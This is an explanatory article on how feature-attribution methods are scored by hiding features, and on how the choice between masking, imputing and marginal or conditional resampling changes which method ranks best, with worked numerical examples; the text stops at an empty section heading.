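# Masking, imputing and resampling features when evaluating attribution methods, and how the choice changes which method ranks best

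## Why do tests of explanations hide features from the model?

An attribution method scores each input feature of a machine-learning model by how much it contributed to one prediction. The features can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the columns of a patient record. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction. To choose among them, researchers commonly hide the features that each method rates highest and measure how far the model's output falls. Most models cannot accept an input with a part missing, so the tester must replace the hidden features with other values, and the choice of replacement can change which method ranks best.

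### Two heatmaps and no answer key

For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, a colour overlay that is reddest where the scores are highest. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) took a photograph that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels "goldfish". They computed heatmaps for that label with RISE, their own method, and with LIME, an older one. The two maps differ, and since the classifier and the photograph are the same, the difference comes entirely from the methods.

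Inspecting heatmaps does not settle which attribution method is better. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two heatmaps, one plausible and one odd, for a picture that a classifier labels as a bird. The odd map may come from a bad attribution method applied to a sound classifier, or from a good method applied to a classifier that uses the wrong part of the picture. The plausible map may also be misleading, since a bad method can produce a sensible-looking map of a classifier that does not work sensibly. Checking either map against a correct answer would require knowing what goes on inside the model, which is what the attribution method is supposed to find out. Researchers know the answer beforehand only in special cases, such as when they plant the evidence themselves.

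Researchers hide features from a model to measure an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model actually relies on. Many image collections come with boxes that people have drawn around the objects, but comparing a heatmap with a box measures plausibility, which is how well the explanation fits human expectations. If a classifier labels a photograph "car" partly because of the road, a heatmap that highlights the road is correct, yet the box would count against it, as Petsiuk and colleagues point out. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. Part of the evidence that it is a 3 is a missing stroke on the left, where there is no ink to outline.

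### The methods that compete

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the class in question, and $x_i$ is feature $i$ of the input $x$. Several methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes slightly. Saliency is the size of the gradient, $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$. Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by $x_i$. SmoothGrad averages the saliency over many copies of the input with random noise added. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, often all zeros, to $x$, and multiplies the result by $x_i - x'_i$. The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network from the output. Each layer divides the amount it receives among its inputs so that the total stays the same.

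Other methods only need to run the model on altered inputs. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the drop in output. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores a pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses its coefficients as scores. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the average change in output when that feature is added to the input, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one by one.

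Attribution methods can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a model with a single feature, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Saliency uses the gradient, which measures the effect of a small change at the input. At $x = 1$ the curve has flattened out, so the gradient is about 0.034 and the feature looks almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients measures the effect of moving the feature from a reference value to its actual value. With a reference of zero, it gives 0.993, the whole rise in the output.

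### How the hiding test works

The test needs nothing except the model, some inputs and the scores:

1. Rank the features of an input from highest score to lowest.
2. Put a replacement where the top feature was (for images, usually a block of pixels) and run the model on the altered input.
3. Record the output for the class that the model originally predicted.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the original is left, and plot the outputs against the share of features hidden.
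5. Compute the area under this curve, average it over many inputs, and do the same for every method. The method with the smallest area ranks first.

If the scores are faithful, the first few steps remove the features the prediction relied on, so the curve drops early and the area under it, called the deletion score, is small. The insertion score reverses the procedure, starting from a fully replaced input and revealing the features from most to least important. The output should then climb quickly, so a larger area is better.

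To write both down, let $N = \{1, \dots, d\}$ be the features, $T_k$ the $k$ features with the highest scores, and $\tilde{x}(S)$ the input in which the features in $S$ keep their values and a replacement fills the other positions. Then

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f\big(\tilde{x}(N \setminus T_k)\big), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f\big(\tilde{x}(T_k)\big).$$

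The model $f(x) = 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3$ outputs 0.9 for the input $(1, 1, 1)$. Replacing the features with zero in the order 1, 2, 3 lowers the output to 0.4, 0.1 and then 0, so a method that ranks them in that order gets a deletion score of 0.35, the average of the four outputs. A method that ranks them 2, 1, 3 produces the outputs 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Its score is 0.40, so it ranks second because lower scores are better.

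A tester can also hide the features in the reverse order. The two orders are called most relevant first and least relevant first, or MoRF and LeRF in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Under LeRF, a good method keeps the output high for as long as possible. LeRF is the insertion test run backwards. An input that shows only the top $k$ features is the same as one that has lost its $d-k$ lowest-ranked features, so the two curves pass through the same altered inputs in opposite order and have the same area. In the example, revealing features 1, 2, 3 gives 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and hiding 3, 2, 1 gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0; both average 0.55. The areas match only if the tester uses the same replacement in both runs and the replacement depends only on which features remain visible. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping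 and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, therefore apply one area formula to both an ordering and its reverse.

The deletion and insertion scores can still rank different methods first. Early deletion steps stay close to the original image, while early insertion steps start from something like a black rectangle. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), heatmaps that sharply highlight a small region therefore tend to do well on deletion, and more spread-out heatmaps on insertion. In that paper's comparison, RISE performed strongly on insertion, while the paper's new method led clearly on deletion.

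### Where the test came from

Samek and colleagues introduced the test for colour images in 2015, extending an earlier procedure that flipped the values of binary pixels. In each image, they replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the picture, with random values. They used random values because they considered a region relevant if changing it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the output. They reported the area over the curve, the average of $f(x) - f(x^{(k)})$, where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. Since $f(x)$ is the same for every attribution method, this ranks methods the same way as the area under the same part of the curve.

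LRP ranked first on all three image collections, tested on 5,040 images from each. Deconvolution, which maps a network's activity back to the pixels, ranked second, and saliency ranked last. On one collection, saliency did worse than a random ordering of the regions.

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the deletion and insertion scores their present form in 2018, using a different replacement for each. For deletion, they set pixels to zero. For insertion, they started with a blurred copy of the image, because a region that appears on a blank canvas can mislead the classifier. An oval patch, for example, may look like a balloon. They found that blurring did not work for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they concern how the classifier reacts to the replacement and have little to do with the heatmaps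 being tested.

RISE came first on both scores. Bach, who had led the work on LRP, also co-wrote the 2015 paper that ranked LRP first. Neither fact makes the results wrong, and Samek and colleagues argue that their test rests on an assumption that doesn't depend on how LRP works. Blücher and colleagues observe that researchers still commonly use the hiding test to show that a new method is superior, and that studies tend to run it in a single configuration.

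For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two related measures. Let $r$ be the words that an attribution method rates highest and $x \setminus r$ the text without them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should weaken the prediction, and sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should nearly restore it. DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words to avoid fixing one length for $r$. They also had words that people had marked as evidence, so they could compare the explanations directly with human judgments. On film reviews, attention weights (numbers inside the network that govern how much each word counts) agreed best with the human marks, followed by gradients and then LIME.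 The order was reversed on comprehensiveness, where LIME scored 0.187, gradients 0.142 and attention 0.129.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) classifies word deletion, masking top pixels, and the deletion and insertion scores as variations on the 2015 procedure, and warns that they share its flaws.

### Comparing two rankings

To put a number on how far two rankings agree, researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ items without ties, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Then

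$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, −1 means that they are exactly opposite, and a value near 0 means that one ranking is of little use for predicting the other. When two heatmaps are compared, the ranked items can be features. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, covering six attribution methods and four tasks, in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

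When two tests are being compared, the ranked items can also be the attribution methods. Petsiuk and colleagues ranked four methods on two networks, and the order was RISE, LIME, Grad-CAM (a method that weights a network's late feature maps by gradients) and occlusion every time, so $\rho$ is 1. Blücher and colleagues open with an example in which the rankings disagree. When they hid the most relevant features first and replaced them with patches from random training images, integrated gradients ranked first, LRP second and saliency third. When a generative image model generated the patches instead, the order became LRP, saliency, integrated gradients. The rank differences are 2, 1 and 1, so $\rho = 1 - 36/24 = -0.5$.

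With so few methods, $\rho$ can take only a few values. For three methods, these are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Swapping the top two methods also lowers $\rho$ by the same amount as swapping the bottom two. With four methods, either swap gives 0.8, even though the first changes which method ranks best.

### Two uses of a replacement

A replacement can enter at two points, and papers use the words "baseline" and "imputer" for both. One is inside the attribution method. Occlusion and RISE need values to cover pixels with, integrated gradients needs a reference input, and Shapley values need the model's output on inputs with some features missing. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice can change the scores, using the model $f(x) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients gives each feature ½ from the reference $(0, 0)$, but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 from $(1, 0)$.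 Blücher and colleagues note that although the theory of Shapley values singles out one formula, each choice of replacement yields its own set of scores.

Features are also replaced during the test, after the scores are final. A tester can evaluate a finished RISE heatmap by replacing pixels with black, noise or blur, regardless of what RISE used to produce the map. The two choices may be the same, as they were when Petsiuk and colleagues dimmed pixels to zero to compute the RISE scores and then set pixels to zero for the deletion test. Saliency doesn't replace features to compute its scores, but the test still does.

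A tester who hides a feature usually has to choose a value to replace it, because most models need a value for every feature. In the RISE experiments, ResNet50 took images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all, and could not run on fewer. No number means "absent" either; in an ordinary colour image, zero means black. Blücher and colleagues list some exceptions, such as tree-based models and transformers, whose structure allows features to be left out. For other models, the tester has to fix a value in advance, estimate one from the visible features or draw values from a distribution. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) calls the replacement simply "a placeholder value" in its definition of the test.

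When a test replaces a feature, the model's output can fall because the old feature is gone or because the new value has its own effect. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, includes an experiment that shows how hard these causes can be to tell apart. The experiment filled in removed pixels using their neighbours, which avoids visible blemishes. Of the three methods compared, integrated gradients produced by far the steepest early fall in the score. Yet in one photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, most of the score was lost after 10% of the pixels were replaced, even though the dog still looked almost intact.

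## What do masking, imputing and resampling assume about the features?

A hiding test requires outputs for inputs with some features missing. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) call a rule that supplies these outputs a subset function. It returns a prediction based on the values of the visible features, and this prediction must not depend on the values of the hidden features. They found that 26 existing explanation methods depend on removing features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which quantity they then track (such as the class probability or the model's loss), and how they condense the results into an explanation. The arguments about removal inside attribution methods also apply to hiding tests.

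### Four ways to compute the missing output

Let $S$ be the visible features and $H = N \setminus S$ the hidden ones, with values $x_S$ and $x_H$. Let $F(x_S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ are visible. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{masking:}\quad & F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_H)\\
\text{imputing:}\quad & F(x_S) = f\big(x_S, \hat{x}_H(x_S)\big)\\
\text{marginal resampling:}\quad & F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_H \sim p(X_H)}\big[f(x_S, X_H)\big]\\
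\text{conditional resampling:}\quad & F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_H \sim p(X_H \mid x_S)}\big[f(x_S, X_H)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

In masking, $r$ is a set of values that the tester fixes in advance, such as all zeros. In imputing, $\hat{x}_H(x_S)$ is a single estimate of the hidden values, computed from the visible ones. Resampling draws many sets of hidden values, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. The draws come from either the marginal distribution $p(X_H)$, which describes how the hidden features vary across the whole dataset, or the conditional distribution $p(X_H \mid x_S)$, which describes how they vary among inputs that share the visible values. If the tester hides a dog's head in a photograph, marginal resampling pastes in the same region from randomly chosen photographs. Conditional resampling pastes in content that plausibly fits the visible body, usually other dogs' heads.

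The four formulas can give four answers for the same hidden feature. Suppose that two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. The model is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2^2$, and for the input $(2, 2)$ it outputs 6. Now the tester hides $x_2$:

- Masking with the mean, 0, gives 2.
- The best estimate of $x_2$ from $x_1 = 2$ is 1.6, so imputing gives $2 + 1.6^2 = 4.56$.
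- Across the whole dataset $X_2^2$ averages 1, so marginal resampling gives 3.
- Among inputs with $x_1 = 2$, $X_2$ has mean 1.6 and variance 0.36, so $X_2^2$ averages $2.56 + 0.36$ and conditional resampling gives 4.92.

The drop in output that the test records for this one feature is therefore anywhere between 1.08 and 4.

Marginal resampling comes in two versions. A tester can copy all the hidden values from one random training example, which preserves the relations among them, or draw each hidden value separately. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example where the two differ. The model is $f(x) = x_1x_2$, and the data contain only the inputs $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, equally often. With both features hidden, copying whole examples gives an average output of 0.5, and separate draws give 0.25. Separate draws create more combinations that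 never occur in reality, but the analysts who took part in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated the Shapley values based on them as the clearest.

Some popular replacements break the rule that the output must not depend on the hidden values. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. LIME breaks the rule less obviously when it explains predictions from tabular data. For a categorical feature, it draws any value except the original, so the draw depends on the value it should hide.

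### The same replacement under different names

The literature uses these words inconsistently. "Mean imputation" replaces a hidden value with the dataset average, which does not depend on the visible features, so it is masking in the sense used here. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses "imputations" for black image patches, a placeholder word in text and column means in tables, all of which are masks. Blücher and colleagues call every replacement an imputer, including the mean. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) calls every replacement a "baseline", even added noise or a patch filled in by an inpainting program.

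Marginal and conditional resampling also have other names. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call them "off-manifold" and "on-manifold". The data manifold is the region of the input space where real data lie.

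The table below lists common replacements. Blücher and colleagues compared five of them on images: the dataset mean, patches from random training images, a single colour drawn from the image, a fill computed from the surrounding pixels, and a diffusion model, which generates content to fit the visible part of the image. The nearest-neighbour row follows *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which finds the $k$ training inputs closest to $x$ on the visible features and uses their values for the hidden ones.

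| Replacement | Operation | Depends on | Assumption | Cost of each altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, black, grey or a mask token | Masking | Nothing | This value means "absent" to the model | One model run |
| Dataset mean | Masking | Training data | Hidden and visible features are independent, and the model is linear | One model run |
| One colour drawn from the image | Resampling | Colours in the image | A plain patch in a familiar colour is no evidence for any class | One run per draw |
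| Fill from surrounding pixels | Imputing | Visible pixels | One smooth guess can stand for everything that might be there | A quick calculation and one run |
| Values from a random training example | Marginal resampling | Training data | Hidden features are independent of visible ones | One run per draw |
| Each value drawn separately | Marginal resampling | Training data | All features are independent of one another | One run per draw |
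| Values from the nearest neighbours | Conditional resampling | Visible features, training data | Examples that look alike on the visible features have similar hidden ones | A search, then one run per neighbour |
| Draws from a fitted normal distribution | Conditional resampling | Visible features, training data | The features are jointly normal | Matrix algebra for each visible set, then one run per draw |
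| Draws from a generative model | Conditional resampling | Visible features, training data | The generator has learned the conditional distribution | One generation and one run per draw, after training the generator |

The number of model runs grows almost in proportion to the number of draws. With 100 image patches, a masking test takes 101 runs per image and attribution method, while a test with ten draws at each step takes 1,001.

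### When does one value mean "absent"?

Masking assumes that the model treats the fixed value as a missing feature. Some models learn to do this because their developers set random features to zero during training. Covert and colleagues prove that the output of an optimally trained model of this kind equals the prediction from the visible features alone, provided that the zeroed features were chosen independently of the input. An ordinary image classifier has not been trained this way, so a black region may count for or against a class.

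The dataset mean has a better justification, which Covert and colleagues trace to Lundberg and Lee, who introduced a widely used family of Shapley-value methods called SHAP in 2017. Mean masking approximates conditional resampling in two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid x_S\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{p(X_H)}\big[f(x_S, X_H)\big] \;\approx\; f\big(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_H]\big).$$

The first step is exact if the hidden features are independent of the visible ones. The second is exact if the model is linear in the hidden features, because only then does the average output equal the output at their average values. Imputing the conditional mean skips the first step but still requires this linearity.

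A model with a single feature isolates the problem with the second step. Let $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $f(x) = x^2$. For the input $x = 0$ the output is 0. The mean of $X$ is also 0, so mean masking changes nothing and the feature appears irrelevant to this prediction. Resampling gives an average output of $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3$, which shows that the feature's actual value was keeping the output 2/3 below average. Marginal and conditional resampling agree here because there is no other feature to condition on. A single draw gives 0 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.47, so 100 draws are needed to reduce the standard error to about 0.05.

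With a second feature, this difference is enough to change which attribution method ranks best. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$ and the input is $(1, 1)$. The features are independent, and each takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. Masking $x_1$ with its mean lowers the output by 1, and masking $x_2$ with its mean lowers it by 0.5. A method that ranks $x_1$ first gets a deletion score of 0.67, and one that ranks $x_2$ first gets 0.83, where lower is better. Resampling $x_1$ lowers the output by only 1/3 on average, because $X_1^2$ is usually 1, while resampling $x_2$ still lowers it by 0.5. The scores become 1.11 and 1.06, so the method that ranks $x_2$ first now does better. Every altered input in this example could occur in the data.

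### What conditional averaging recovers

Conditional resampling has a property that the other replacements lack. Suppose that the model is perfect, in the sense that $f(x)$ is the true probability $p(c \mid x)$ of class $c$ given the whole input. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid x_S\big] = \int p(c \mid x_S, x_H)\, p(x_H \mid x_S)\, dx_H = \int p(c, x_H \mid x_S)\, dx_H = p(c \mid x_S).$$

The first equality expands the average, the second multiplies the two probabilities into a joint probability, and the third sums over all possible values of the hidden features. The result is the true probability of the class given the visible features alone. A deletion curve then plots how well the remaining features predict the class, unaffected by artificial patches or impossible inputs.

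Covert and colleagues also prove that, for any given data distribution, conditional averaging is the only way to extend a model to partial inputs without violating the laws of probability. Marginal resampling meets this condition if hidden and visible features are independent. Drawing each feature separately meets it for an imaginary dataset whose features are all independent of each other, and masking meets it for one in which every input consists of the fixed values.

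Frye and colleagues checked the property on survey data. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict whether a person had taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. With so few possible combinations of answers, they could sample the conditional distribution directly from the data. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers. These forests needed no replacement values, because each used only its own subset. Importance scores computed from the separate forests' accuracy agreed with the original forest's conditional scores.

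The derivation assumes a perfect model, which nobody has. With an imperfect model, conditional averaging gives the model's average output over plausible completions of the input, which is still reasonable to measure. The derivation also requires the conditional distribution, and that requirement is harder to relax.

### Learning the conditional distribution

One way to sample from $p(X_H \mid x_S)$ is to look up the training examples that match $x$ on the visible features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when features are continuous, because exact matches almost never occur. If no other example shares any of $x$'s feature values, $x$ matches only itself while at least one feature is visible. In a hiding test, the output would then stay at $f(x)$ until the last feature was hidden, and all attribution methods would tie.

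Sundararajan and Najmi used a diabetes dataset with 442 patients and tried counting values as matches if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the patient's own. The two tolerances produced different scores, and Sundararajan and Najmi saw no clear way to decide how much to smooth.

Other approaches assume a shape for the distribution. If the features are jointly normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the expected hidden values are

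$$\mathbb{E}[X_H \mid x_S] = \mu_H + \Sigma_{HS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S),$$

where $\Sigma_{SS}$ holds the covariances among the visible features and $\Sigma_{HS}$ those between hidden and visible ones. Each set of visible features needs its own matrix inverse. For exact Shapley values that means $2^d$ sets. A hiding test needs only about $d$ sets per ranking, but every input and every attribution method can bring a different ranking and therefore different sets.

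For complex data, Frye and colleagues trained a generative model that can fill in any set of hidden features. They also developed a shortcut that doesn't generate features, which trains a second model to predict $f(x)$ from inputs with random features blanked out. If training minimizes squared error, the best possible second model outputs the conditional average directly. The test results then depend on how well the second model has learned to predict the first. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on many tables for the estimation.

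All of these approaches assume that their estimates are accurate, instead of assuming that the features are independent. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that conditional methods inherit the errors of the density estimator. Imputing also depends on an estimate, and it further assumes that one value can represent the whole range of plausible values.

### A feature and its unused copy

Even when the conditional distribution is known perfectly, a test can give a high score to an explanation that is wrong about the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a minimal example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two binary features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, each with probability 1/2, and the model $f(x) = x_1$ ignores $x_2$.

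Consider the input $(1, 1)$, for which the output is 1, and two attribution methods. The first correctly ranks $x_1$ on top, and the second ranks the unused copy $x_2$ on top. With conditional resampling, hiding $x_1$ doesn't change the output, because the visible $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1$ was 1. Hiding $x_2$ doesn't change it either. The output falls to 0.5 only when both features are hidden, so the two methods tie. With marginal resampling, hiding $x_1$ alone lowers the output to 0.5, while hiding $x_2$ alone has no effect.

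| Replacement | Outputs and deletion score, $x_1$ ranked first | Outputs and deletion score, $x_2$ ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional resampling | 1, 1, 0.5; score 0.83 | 1, 1, 0.5; score 0.83 |
| Marginal resampling | 1, 0.5, 0.5; score 0.67 | 1, 1, 0.5; score 0.83 |
| Masking with zero | 1, 0, 0; score 0.33 | 1, 1, 0; score 0.67 |

Shapley values show the same pattern. For this input, the conditional version assigns ¼ to each feature, while the marginal version assigns the full ½ to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$.

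In this example the marginal test looks better, since it is the only one of the two resampling tests that identifies the feature the model uses. But it does so by running the model on $(0, 1)$, an input that never occurs. That is harmless for $f(x) = x_1$, but not for $g(x) = 5x_2 - 4x_1$. The two models give the same output on both inputs that do occur, so no amount of training data could be used to distinguish them. At $(0, 1)$, $g$ outputs 5, so hiding $x_1$ in the marginal test *raises* its output from 1 to 3. The conditional test gives identical results for $f$ and $g$.

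Frye and colleagues argue more generally that whenever features are tied to one another by an equation, a developer can add that equation to any part of the model without changing its predictions on real data. Doing so changes the marginal scores but not the conditional ones. *InstaSHAP* (2025) likewise criticizes masking and marginal resampling for putting too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the data's statistics.

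### The case for marginal replacement

The dispute over these two kinds of resampling began with SHAP, because Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional distribution but used the marginal one as an approximation when computing them. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) treated this approximation as an error. They warned that assuming independent features can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and extended the SHAP software to handle dependent features.

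Janzing and colleagues replied that the approximation had been right all along and the definition wrong. Their argument is causal. They distinguish the real features of an object, such as a person's height and weight, from the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the world, height and weight go together. Entering a different weight, however, does not change the height that was entered. To find out what the entered weight does to the output, one should hold it fixed and let the other inputs vary as they normally do, regardless of the weight. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value that someone sets rather than observes,

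$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p(X_H)}\big[f(x_S, X_H)\big],$$

which is marginal resampling. The argument does not require any knowledge of what causes what in the world, only that the inputs cause the output.

Janzing and colleagues support the marginal approach with experiments on linear models, in which the marginal scores came much closer to the true contributions. These experiments are weak evidence because the "true contribution" of feature $i$ was its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. Chen and colleagues note that this is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal scores could differ from the true contributions only through estimation error.

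Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditional replacement on practical grounds. Their diabetes model used only three of ten features, yet the conditional scores of the other seven were not zero. An auditor checking whether a model ignores a protected attribute could therefore wrongly conclude that it does not. They prefer a fixed baseline, which is masking, and prove that Shapley values computed this way are the only scores that satisfy a list of axioms, one of which is that unused features score zero. A baseline can also be chosen to suit the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could include the applicant's own age, so that the explanation mentions only things the applicant can change. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that in some situations no single baseline is compelling.

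### The case against impossible inputs

The main objection to marginal replacement is that it tests the model on inputs that could not exist. Hooker and Mentch raised this objection in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) against an older technique, which shuffles one column of a table and measures the loss of accuracy. When features depend on each other, shuffling forces the model to extrapolate, and flexible models extrapolate badly. Hooker and Mentch found misleading importance scores even in quite simple examples. Every alternative they list, such as training a new model after shuffling, takes more computation. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives examples of what a shuffled table can contain, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

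Frye and colleagues measured the damage on 10,000 generated data points, for which they knew the right answer. Each point had 20 features. In a normal point, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features showed the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, separated the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five features. Marginal Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was hardly any noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often. The marginal calculation creates new outliers because it mixes features from points with different hidden values. A hiding test would have the same problem, because replacing the five faulty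 features with those of a random data point would make them match the other 15 only about half the time.

Advocates of marginal replacement can answer that a model is a function with a definite output for every input, and that its behaviour on odd inputs is part of the model. The documentation for *shapr* (2025), software that computes conditional Shapley values, argues instead that the output has little practical relevance for implausible feature combinations unlike any seen in training.

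The two sides can also interpret the same result in opposite ways. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for responding to the person's sex. The second network made the same predictions as the first for 98.5% of the people. Sex had no importance in the second network according to the marginal scores, but about as much as before according to the conditional scores, because other features reveal a person's sex. The marginal result correctly describes the network's response to that one input, but it does not show that the predictions no longer differ between men and women. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this kind of conditional score as a false alarm, while Frye and colleagues regard it as detecting a proxy.

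### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues proposed choosing between marginal scores, which are "true to the model", and conditional scores, which are "true to the data", according to their purpose. They illustrated the difference with a linear model that predicts mortality from health records without using body mass index. Body mass index has a marginal score of zero but a nonzero conditional score, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features that the model uses.

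They argue that for a bank's customers, the model matters. They trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional Shapley values, and then replaced up to ten features with their dataset means in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This experiment is a hiding test with mean masking, and the marginal ranking was certain to win it, because setting feature $i$ to its mean in a logistic regression lowers the log odds by exactly $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the marginal score. The reason to prefer marginal scores here is therefore that applicants want to know what would change this model's decision, not that the marginal ranking did better in the test.

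A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response uses the model only as a means of finding them. Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. An Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal scores. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

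Faithfulness concerns what the model relies on, so by this division a faithfulness test should use marginal resampling. Chen and colleagues consider truth to the model the right aim for most uses of explanations. But both of their applications use linear models, which extrapolate in a straight line. Most hiding tests on images involve deep networks, which may not extrapolate so predictably. A large drop after marginal resampling can mean that the network relied on the hidden feature, or that its output is erratic when the input mixes two photographs. A small drop after conditional resampling is also ambiguous, because the network may have ignored the hidden feature or the fill may have restored it from its neighbours.

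Users of Shapley values have not agreed on a convention that testers could adopt either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version the standard, but according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, use the marginal version by default. The 2026 paper also found no earlier method for computing valid confidence intervals for conditional scores when features are dependent, because such intervals would have to account for the error in estimating a conditional distribution for every possible set of visible features.

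## Why can the winner change even for a linear model?

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its output cannot become erratic on strange inputs, and its weights show exactly how it uses each feature. The choice of replacement still changes which attribution method gets the best deletion score, so erratic outputs cannot be the only reason why tests rank methods differently.

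### The drop from one replacement

Write the model as $f(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If a tester replaces feature $i$ with the value $r_i$, all other terms stay the same and the output falls by

$$\delta_i = w_i x_i - w_i r_i = w_i(x_i - r_i).$$

When $\delta_i$ is negative, the output rises. If the replacement values are fixed in advance, hiding several features lowers the output by the sum of their drops. A feature that the tester hides at step $j$ stays hidden until the end, so its drop counts in $d - j + 1$ of the altered inputs. With $\pi(j)$ as the feature hidden at step $j$,

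$$\text{deletion} = f(x) - \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (d-j+1)\,\delta_{\pi(j)}.$$

Suppose a feature with a small drop comes directly before one with a larger drop. Swapping them lowers the score by the difference between their drops, divided by $d+1$, so the best order runs from the largest $\delta_i$ to the smallest.

This order depends on $r$ as well as on the model and the input. If no weight is zero, every order is the best one for some set of replacement values. To give feature $i$ any desired drop $c_i$, the tester can set $r_i = x_i - c_i/w_i$, although the resulting values may be implausible. The effect of replacing a feature with zero also depends on its units. If a developer converts a temperature from degrees Celsius to kelvins and adjusts $b$ to match, the predictions stay the same, but zero now means absolute zero and the drop changes by about $273w_i$.

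Switching to the insertion score does not help here, because a method that does well on deletion does equally well on insertion. The drops from hiding the top $k$ features and from hiding all the others add up to the total drop, $f(x) - f(r)$. The two outputs therefore add up to $f(x) + f(r)$, and so do the deletion and insertion scores.

### When the mean can stand in for random draws

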